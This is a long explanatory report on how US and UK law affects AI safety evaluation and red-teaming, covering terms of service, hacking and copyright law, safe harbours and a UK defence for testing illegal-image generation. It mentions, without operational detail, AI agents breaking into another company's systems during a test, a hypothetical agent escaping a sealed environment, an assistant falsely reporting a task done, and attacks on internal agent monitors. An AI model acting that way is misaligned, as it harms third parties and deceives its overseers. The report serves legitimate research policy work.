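# How regulation shapes AI safety research and the organisations that do it

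## Who does AI safety research and where the law reaches it

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the harm that AI systems can cause, including harm from dangerous abilities and from behaviour their developers did not intend. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build these models, and most keep them on their own computers. A researcher who wants to study one therefore usually needs an account, a contract or sometimes a desk at the developer's office. The law affects each of these arrangements. It can also affect researchers who need nothing from any company, because some tests may be crimes no matter who runs them.

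The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, sorts technical AI safety work into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Legal questions arise mostly in risk assessment, because it involves testing a model that generally belongs to someone else. The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Red teaming is the adversarial version, in which the tester tries to make the system fail or misbehave.

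### The organisations

There are few third-party evaluators, meaning people or organisations outside the developer that carry out evaluations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has roughly 21 to 50 staff, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Government institutes can be larger. The UK AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Even so, Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

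University groups also do some of the work. Princeton HAL, for example, is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association in which evaluators agree on common standards. Commercial firms have begun to enter the field. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

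Developers' own teams also do safety research, with far more staff and computing power than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which these teams assess a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them. Occasionally they assess other developers' models, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's. In-house testers don't have to negotiate access, but they work for a company with a release date.

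### Four kinds of work

The cheapest way to test a model is to open an account after its release and type in prompts. A more systematic tester writes software that sends prompts through the developer's API, the interface through which programs query a model. Both methods give the tester black-box access, meaning she sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A few people with a modest budget can learn a good deal this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released systems, including weaknesses in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own customisation service.

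Researchers can have difficulty getting permission to test companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. The model can also change during testing. Brundage and colleagues describe providers who, without telling anyone, update a model in the middle of an evaluation or swap in a weaker one when their servers are busy.

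Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to fix problems before launch. British and American government testers have found safety problems that companies then addressed before release. To test an unreleased model, evaluators need an agreement with the developer that settles what they may test and publish. The two sides usually negotiate it privately and keep it confidential. Evaluators may get a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual refusals, so that they can see what the safeguards block. They rarely get much time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Staffing is also difficult because specialists must be available at ten to fourteen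 days' notice.

Some risks come from how a company uses and supervises a model rather than from the model itself. An embedded assessment addresses these by bringing outsiders into the company with nearly the same access as its employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such work requires access to internal systems, documents and staff, as well as terms agreed in advance on security, independence and legal protection. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The employee found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about and that an evaluator with an ordinary account could not have looked for.

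Research on openly available models needs the least cooperation from developers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, look inside it and retrain it. No company can cut off researchers' access, and the downloaded copy doesn't change, so another group can repeat the experiment. Researchers can even retrain a model to be harmful, to learn how much damage it could do if misused. They need computing power and engineers more than permission. Other people can also remove the safeguards, which is why Bengio and colleagues treat these models as both a benefit to research and a risk to manage. They also estimate that open models trail the most advanced models by three to twelve months, so a finding about an open model may come late, or may not apply to the closed model that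 people are worried about.

Groups can take part in an AI evaluation without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing. The study found no record of Kenya running a model. Across the cases studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control its computing power, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence. The study relies on published documents, so it would miss unpublished work. Still, it explains why a right to test may be of little use to a group that cannot pay for the test or repeat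 it.

### Five ways law acts on the work

Laws on hacking, copyright and illegal images can forbid a safety test, because they apply to researchers as they do to everyone else unless a legislature has made an exception. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaches its terms of service, and can also sue. Whoever runs a test may also be liable if it goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over a series of incidents, including a test in which AI agents broke into another company's systems.

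The law can also permit what it would otherwise forbid. A statutory exemption makes a forbidden act lawful for named people or purposes. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects people from legal action or account suspension if they keep to stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). They adapt the US Justice Department's definition of good faith, which is testing in a manner designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to promote safety or security.

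In practice, a legal protection's value to a researcher depends on who has to honour it. A company that promises not to sue binds only itself, not a prosecutor or another company whose server the test happened to touch. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers describes how prosecutors will use their discretion, and a later administration can withdraw it. A statutory exemption lasts until the legislature repeals it and protects researchers against everyone it covers, but it gives no protection to a researcher who falls just outside its wording. The same distinction matters in antitrust law, where Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns companies that want to cooperate on safety not to confuse exemptions with agency guidance or enforcement discretion.

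A third option is to require developers to let outsiders examine them. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet made third-party evaluation compulsory, which is right only if evaluation is distinguished from audit, a check of a company's practices against a stated standard or legal duty. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its published safety procedures exactly without establishing whether the model was dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed a version of Anthropic's safety framework that made this distinction, promising roughly annual outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An evaluator may learn a great deal about the model without finding out whether anyone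 at the company reads the evaluation report.

Tax and charity law also affects safety research, though less visibly, by governing who may give what to whom. Evaluators rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Even an evaluator that refuses fees may depend on developers for access or, like METR, for free use of their models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The article also reports a proposal that companies and governments pay into a common pool, so that no developer pays its own evaluator. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers and an industry levy as other possible sources of funding but decline to recommend one.

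Finally, law can set standards and licences for the people who do the work. In 2026 California adopted one law on standards for independent verification organisations, which are AI auditors that the state recognises as expert, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Such recognition might keep out incompetent or compromised auditors, but it might also exclude small groups that cannot afford the paperwork. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries that if assessment is compulsory, companies will do the minimum the rule demands and lose interest in doing more.

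Developers already do a fair amount for outside evaluators that no law requires, but these commitments depend on the company's intentions. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". When the company published its programme in November, safety researchers complained that the real access was far narrower (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Because the promise was voluntary, they had no obvious way to enforce it. By contrast, a California law requires large AI companies to disclose how they assess certain severe risks, with a possible fine of $1 million per violation (CNA, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

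The boundary between voluntary commitments and binding law is blurred in places. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to be meeting its duties under the EU AI Act, which is binding. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can pursue companies for deceptive practices, and CNA notes that this could cover inaccurate claims about safeguards. A company may therefore face action over a safety promise that proves false, even if nobody could enforce the promise itself.

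### What the evidence is like

Most of the evidence on how these rules affect safety work comes from statutes, policies, court filings, published reports and the testimony of people in the field. Controlled studies are scarce. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delay a project or pick a less sensitive topic for fear of suspension, drawing on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Those discussions are decent evidence that the fear exists, but not of how much research it has prevented.

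Empirical evidence on ways of paying auditors is similarly limited, according to Brundage and colleagues. The exception they cite is a 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with auditors of polluting firms in India. Its lessons may well transfer to AI, but nobody has run an equivalent experiment there. In January 2026 the American standards agency, NIST (2026), published a report on how one could evaluate the impact of AI standards, which suggests that work on measuring it is still at an early stage. Claims that a law has encouraged or discouraged safety research are therefore hard to assess, because usually nobody knows what would have happened without the law.

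### Three people and a new model

A nonprofit with three staff that wants to test whether a new model's safeguards hold needs money before it can start. A foundation might offer it a grant, and the model's developer might offer free credits. The nonprofit would then need to know whether it could accept both and still count as an independent charity for tax purposes.

They open an account, though its terms of service forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, which is what they plan to do. Would that only be a breach of contract, or could it also be an offence under hacking or copyright law? One of the three lives in London and wants to check whether the model will generate sexual images of children. If it does, she will have an illegal image on her computer. Does any exemption cover her?

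Next, the three researchers give the model tools and let it act as an agent inside a test environment that is meant to be sealed. The model finds a gap and gets into a stranger's server. Who is liable, the researchers or the developer?

If that goes well, they may ask to test the developer's next model before release. Must the company reply, and would the answer be different under EU law? If the company sends a contract with a long confidentiality clause, they have to work out whether they may publish an unfavourable result or take it to a regulator. While they are working in the developer's office, an employee may tell them about a problem outside the agreed scope. Does the law protect the employee for speaking, and them for repeating it? If a government institute wants to compare findings with them, what may it do with information that a company gave it in confidence?

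Another developer hears about the three and asks them to carry out its annual audit. Are they allowed to do that without official recognition? Several companies then propose a meeting to agree to hold back any model that fails the nonprofit's test. Does competition law let competitors agree on when to release their products if the aim is safety? The three also decide to run the same test on a Chinese model with a partner in Shanghai. Whose rules does the partner have to follow?

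## Testing released models from outside under US hacking and copyright law

A researcher in the United States who tests a released model through an ordinary account faces three sets of rules. The developer's terms of service are her contract with the company. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, depends on whether she had permission to use the company's computers as she did. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. A test can breach the contract without violating either statute, and an act that is safe under copyright law can still be risky under hacking law.

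### What the terms of service prohibit

A developer's terms usually include a usage policy, which lists what users may not do with the model or ask it to produce. Safety testers often need to ask for those same things to find out whether the model will refuse. The proposal for an AI safe harbour grew out of this conflict. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several already promised some legal protection to outsiders who reported problems, but most of these promises covered only traditional security issues, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to anyone whose findings might embarrass the company.

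Cohere and OpenAI were partial exceptions. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary that some of the study's authors wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the study, though the authors thought its scope was still ambiguous.

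The companies disclosed little about how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users a justification for enforcement, and the study found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The authors knew of good-faith researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. Outsiders therefore cannot check how typical these cases were.

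The study describes one case. Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly banned him and kept his subscription fees, but he opened further accounts and finished the project.

Researchers seem to have adapted by testing models that carried less risk. Most of the testing that Longpre and colleagues knew about involved OpenAI's models, for which enforcement was often lax, or Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and test without an account. They note that their evidence is biased because they had spoken to people who chose to do safety research and not to those who had given up on it. Their review describes policies as of early 2024. Companies can change their terms at any time, so researchers planning a test today would need to check the current ones.

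A researcher who breaks a company's terms may lose her account, and the company can also sue her for breach of contract. To recover more than a token sum, the company would generally have to prove that her test caused it a loss. The larger fear is that breaking the terms might also be a crime.

### What counts as unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also lets companies sue, usually if they can show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. If every breach of a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a tester who typed a prompt that the terms forbid would be committing a federal offence.

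The Supreme Court rejected a reading of that kind in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money, although department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it was irrelevant under the statute. Under the majority's test, which it compared to a gate that is either up or down, a person exceeds authorised access by getting into parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases.

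This is encouraging for a researcher with a working account, because using a model she is allowed to access for a purpose the developer dislikes looks much like Van Buren's search. However, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can limit access or whether a contract or written policy can too, so a developer could still argue that its terms had put part of the service off limits. The researcher would be in a much weaker position if her prompts caused the system to reveal another customer's conversations, because she was never entitled to see them.

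Her legal position also changes once the company has told her to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaching a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. But Power Ventures, a business that collected Facebook data with its users' consent, kept accessing the site after Facebook explicitly withdrew permission, and the court held that this was access without authorisation. The case predates *Van Buren* and did not involve safety research, but it is the obvious precedent for a developer to cite against a banned tester who returns under a new account.

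In its 2022 charging policy, the Justice Department said that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. It also told prosecutors not to bring cases merely because someone had broken the terms of a service open to the public. It warned that calling something research does not excuse bad faith, such as finding a flaw to extort money from the owner. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

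Researchers have some reason to fear litigation. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues cite this as evidence that the fear is reasonable. The evidence is fairly weak, because OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit and did not bring a hacking claim against a safety researcher. But the case might well lead an academic with no legal department to choose another topic.

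### Flaws that are not security flaws

The Justice Department defines good-faith security research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". That wording suits AI systems less well than ordinary software. The usual worry with ordinary software is that an intruder will get in, but AI systems can do harm without anyone breaking in.

Legal protections written for security research may not cover testing AI models for other kinds of problems. A tester who finds that an AI assistant will show one customer's files to another has found a security flaw by any definition. A tester might also find that the assistant writes weaker job references for applicants with African names, or tells its user that it has finished a task when it has not. These problems may be more serious than the leaked files, but they involve no attacker and no escaped data. Harley Geiger and Tanvi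 Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, say that testing for inaccuracy, toxic language, copyright infringement and synthetic intimate images may also fall outside these protections. They note that companies' own schemes for reporting vulnerabilities usually have the same limit.

Some cases are in between, such as when a model gives dangerous instructions because its safeguards have failed. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the safeguard is a security control and its failure a vulnerability, but few researchers would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

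The second part of the Justice Department's policy reduces the problem because it covers breaches of terms regardless of what the researcher was looking for. But a researcher studying deception still has a weaker claim to official tolerance than one studying data leaks, even if both use the same account in the same way.

### Digital locks and the 2024 decision

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 to stop people from copying films and software by breaking their encryption. It prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. Under the statute, to circumvent a measure is to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure, such as a password, effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a user must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority,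 to get to the work.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, can exempt groups of users whose lawful activities the ban hinders. An existing exemption for good-faith security research requires the researcher to work on a lawfully acquired device or to have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. A chatbot runs on its developer's computers, so an uninvited tester meets neither condition, even if she is looking for a security flaw.

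IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would have let researchers get past access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their findings and methods. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported a version covering "trustworthiness" research more broadly. So did a group of academics, several of whom had co-written the safe-harbour study. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also wrote in favour of protecting AI research. Opponents included bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that an exemption would help pirates.

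In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed her recommendations in full. Her reasoning was much more favourable to the researchers than the refusal was. She concluded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that most of what they described was not circumvention.

She first considered whether the researchers' use of accounts violated section 1201. A login system is a standard example of an access control, and someone who hacked through one could violate the section. The researchers, however, had used valid credentials, sometimes in ways the terms prohibited. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission. She therefore concluded that opening a new account after a ban was also outside section 1201,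 but warned in a footnote that she was not approving the conduct.

The Register took a similar view of rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. These limits don't require a key or password, and software that slows itself down to stay under the cap is closer to obeying the limit than breaking it.

The most important question for safety testers was whether a model's safeguards control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the statute requires. Developers filter what goes into and comes out of a model, add hidden instructions to users' prompts and train the model to refuse some requests. The Register found that none of these measures qualifies, because a nearly endless variety of prompts gets through without any key. The record also did not show that the system handles a prompt that produces a forbidden answer differently from any other prompt. The Register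 reached the same conclusion about fine-tuning, in which users train a model further on their own data. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so the original safety training is unlikely to count as an effective access control.

She also doubted whether a person chatting with a hosted model gains access to a copyrighted work, since the copyright status of AI models is unsettled. If a copyright claim did reach the question of fair use, she thought all four factors would favour the researchers.

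### Why the Office refused an exemption

An exemption can only remove obstacles that section 1201 creates. The researchers had to show that they could do their work lawfully if not for the ban on circumvention, but most of their evidence concerned suspended accounts, undisclosed changes to models and refusals to sell them more usage. The Copyright Office attributed these difficulties to the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

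The examples in the record supported this. One study cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts to get past the chatbot's safeguards. The study did not say that American copyright law had been a consideration. Southen had kept opening accounts, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. The researchers cited Longpre and colleagues for the claim that the law discouraged research, but the Office found no specific example in that paper of a project abandoned because of section 1201. The Office also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that tests outside its terms were illegal.

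The demand for examples is understandable but hard to meet, because people rarely publish papers about experiments they decided not to run. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, gave more weight to academics who said that section 1201 discouraged them apart from any fear for their accounts. It supported an exemption for trustworthiness research that would not require a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission.

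The NTIA agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits. It disagreed about prompts that get a model to reveal its system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives it), which it thought could violate section 1201. A company's lawyers could make the same argument. The Register's view should carry some weight with a judge, but it does not bind the courts, and it depends on the practices the researchers described.

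Geiger and Chopra nonetheless thought that researchers had gained something, because anyone threatened under section 1201 for ordinary prompting can now cite an official opinion that the threat is baseless. They caution that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the decision does not change the CFAA. Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

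The next three-yearly review began in June 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on the law of security research, reported that four of the petitions submitted asked to renew the existing exemption for security research. On October 28 the Register announced that she intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. The security exemption is therefore likely to continue until October 2030.

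The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the contested renewal and the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month after that. It is unclear from the Office's summary whether any of the ten classes covers AI trustworthiness research. If nobody petitioned for it by the August 2026 deadline, the next regular opportunity will be three years later. Anyone who tries again will need better evidence than in 2024, ideally a researcher's account of a particular test that section 1201 stopped her from running.

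### A researcher loses her account

Suppose a university researcher is testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to patients who seem poor. The company's terms of service prohibit attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and some of her prompts attempt this. After four months, the company suspends her account without explanation, but she has her results and wants to publish them.

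The contract probably entitled the company to suspend her account. The company could also sue, but it might struggle to prove damages, and suing an academic over a study of medical bias would draw attention to the study. She should check whether the terms she accepted contain a confidentiality clause or restrict the publication of test results. If they don't, she keeps the right to publish what she has already found, even without the account.

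The researcher sent her prompts through a valid account, and after *Van Buren* a forbidden purpose alone should not make that a crime under the CFAA. Publishing a paper doesn't involve accessing anyone's computer. She would be at risk if she opened a new account to run more tests, because the company has now withdrawn its permission and could rely on *Power Ventures*. The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research might not protect her, since medical bias isn't a security flaw.

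Section 1201 should worry her least. On the Copyright Office's reasoning, neither her prompts nor a new account would count as circumvention, even though opening a new account is risky under hacking law. Section 1201 also restricts the distribution of tools for breaking digital locks, but if the safeguards don't count as locks, she could release her testing software without breaching that restriction. She could reduce the risk of misuse by reporting the flaw first, waiting the 90 days customary in security research, and leaving the most harmful outputs out of her paper, as many of the researchers in the Office's record did.

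She can probably publish as long as she stays off the service, which is a better outcome than many researchers seem to expect. But without her account, she can't repeat the tests when a reviewer asks for more data or check whether the company has fixed the problem. Any other projects that relied on the account stop too. None of the three layers of American law gives her a way to get the account back, although companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against certain evaluators.

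### What a safe harbour would add

Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour, each of which would address one of the risks in this example. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would commit to treating good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, bringing no claim under the DMCA, and waiving any of its terms that prohibited the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

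The technical commitment concerns researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, set up an independent and timely review of requests for access, and offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended. It would restore the account of anyone whose appeal showed that the research was in good faith. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

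In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covered, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also have to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period after reporting it.

An open letter accompanying the study asked companies to adopt both commitments and attracted more than 350 signatures. OpenAI changed its policy in response to a draft of the study, which suggests that the campaign had some effect even before the letter came out.

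In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other businesses, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard version that its customers can adopt. It offers by contract some of the protection that the Copyright Office declined to provide by rule, in a decision HackerOne had described as *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, adopters recognise good-faith AI research as authorised and agree not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

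HackerOne wrote this framework for AI testing. A separate framework, introduced in 2022, covers security research on traditional software, and customers can adopt both. The AI framework mostly resembles the legal commitment that Longpre and colleagues drafted. A limited exemption from the terms might prevent some suspensions, but the published description includes no right to appeal or to have an account restored.

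The framework also applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from OpenAI can adopt the safe harbour and authorise tests of its assistant, but it can't waive OpenAI's terms. A researcher would need to know whose computers her test will reach to tell what the safe harbour covers.

Help Net Security's report of the launch lists no adopters, so it is no evidence that any of the main AI developers has signed up. For now, researchers would have to check each company's own programme for the promise. An evaluator with enough bargaining power may negotiate a similar clause in a contract, but someone with an ordinary account has to accept the terms on offer.

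Longpre and colleagues note that asking a model for certain kinds of content can be a crime whatever the reason, particularly with image and video generators. Because no company can waive criminal law, they recommend that governments create protections. The UK has done this for tests involving illegal images. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to protect independent AI safety research and encourage payments to people who report harmful model behaviour. A statute could bind prosecutors and every developer, including those that would never offer protections voluntarily.

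### The developers' case for restrictions

Developers have good reason to be wary of exempting researchers from their usage policies. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the company may see only his prompts, which could be identical to a real researcher's. If it exempts anyone who mentions research, the policy will stop only people who are unwilling to lie or don't think of it.

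Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection should depend on conduct, judged afterwards. A person who used the answers to hurt someone, or who never reported the flaw, would have broken the conditions and could not claim the safe harbour. Malicious users would face the same legal risks as before, and the company would still have to prevent misuse.

This works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less well for decisions about suspending accounts. A company that sees a user getting dangerous information from its model has to decide immediately whether to cut him off. Learning six months later that he had lied about being a researcher may come too late to prevent harm. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling real researchers from impostors is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour. They suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance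 and give them access through traceable credentials, with the vetting organisation responsible for any misuse. For companies unwilling to let others help decide who gets access, they propose an independently reviewed appeal after a suspension.

Vetting by outsiders would reduce the risk of impostors and make it harder for a company to exclude its critics, but it might exclude people who don't belong to an institution. Southen, an artist with a subscription, would have needed a sponsor before he could start.

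The developers' argument has become stronger as models have become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own risk scale, and limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to users it had vetted. Google released a specialised cybersecurity model only to "trusted defenders". It is hard to argue that either company should have given those abilities to anyone who opened an account and promised not to misuse them. But the companies do the vetting themselves, and according to *Policy Pulse* neither has published its criteria, so a researcher they reject cannot tell whether they considered her dangerous, unqualified or inconvenient to them.

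## The UK exemption for testing whether models produce illegal images

In the UK, making or possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if no real child appears in it. A researcher who tests an image generator's safeguards may therefore commit an offence if the model produces such an image. A developer can vet researchers and give them access to its model, but it can't protect them from prosecution.

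British law covered synthetic images decades before generative AI. In 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but may be computer-generated. A 2009 statute added offences for some images that don't look like photographs, such as cartoons. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson says it may be uncertain which offence applies to a highly realistic image with recognisably artificial features. Either way, a tester who generated such an image would probably have committed an offence.

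The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes creating or possessing this material as illegal "in all contexts" in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. This is a slight overstatement, because the 1978 Act has defences for the intelligence agencies and for people who need to make an image to prevent or investigate crime. A developer's staff could argue that safety tests prevent crime, but they would have to prove it at their own trial.

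### What Parliament enacted

In November 2025 the UK government proposed amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill that would give authorised testers a defence. The bill already contained a power to authorise testing to investigate image generators built to produce child abuse images. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the amendments replaced this with a wider power that covers ordinary AI models and other illegal images, including extreme pornography and intimate images of adults who have not consented.

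The bill received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reported, and the two sections on testing came into force on June 29. But section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 protects people only through regulations. The Secretary of State can make regulations giving a defence to people the minister has authorised, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. As of November 2026 the government does not appear to have made any. Until it does, the London researcher in the three-person nonprofit has no more protection than she had before the Act.

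The power covers tests of whether someone made or adapted a technology to create illegal images, and tests of whether a technology could create them, whatever its intended purpose. Mainstream developers will mostly need the second kind. The defence can also extend to acts "in connection with" a test, which would presumably include keeping the results long enough to study them.

Section 112 lists the offences to which regulations can provide a defence. For England and Wales, these offences cover indecent photographs and other prohibited images of children, extreme pornography, images of strangulation or suffocation, obscene publications and intimate images of adults. The list also includes possession of a "paedophile manual", so the defence could cover testing whether models produce written advice on abusing children. The list for Northern Ireland has no offence specific to intimate images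 of adults.

The minister can amend these lists by regulation and may need to do so soon, because Section 112 omits two new offences. Since November 6, 2026, it has been an offence to possess or publish pornographic images of sex between relatives, or of people pretending to be under 16, according to the law firm PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). Someone whose test produced such an image would have to rely on the ordinary defence of having a legitimate reason to possess it.

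The Act leaves the choice of testers to the minister. In its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. The minister can also authorise government staff. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". The Act does not exclude academics working alone, but they seem unlikely to be among the first authorised. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations, which the government regards as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

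The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and let the minister change, suspend or withdraw it. They can also require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult industry, child safety groups, police and academics on the conditions. Until the conditions are set, nobody can tell whether a small nonprofit could afford to comply.

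The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model or other tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026. In the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Home Office says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But a researcher who wanted to study one of those models could commit an offence just by having a copy. The testing defence can cover this offence too, and without it such research would be hard to do lawfully outside the police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

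### The case for testing

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, welcomed the proposal. The IWF (2025) argued that existing law made thorough testing difficult because a tester who accidentally created an illegal image would commit an offence. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the change "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release.

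The government published its proposal alongside IWF figures comparing the first ten months of 2024 and 2025. Confirmed reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 to 426. Each report refers to a web page, which may contain many images. The total number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, and the number depicting children aged two or under rose from 5 to 92.

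The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from an implied 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images, more than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

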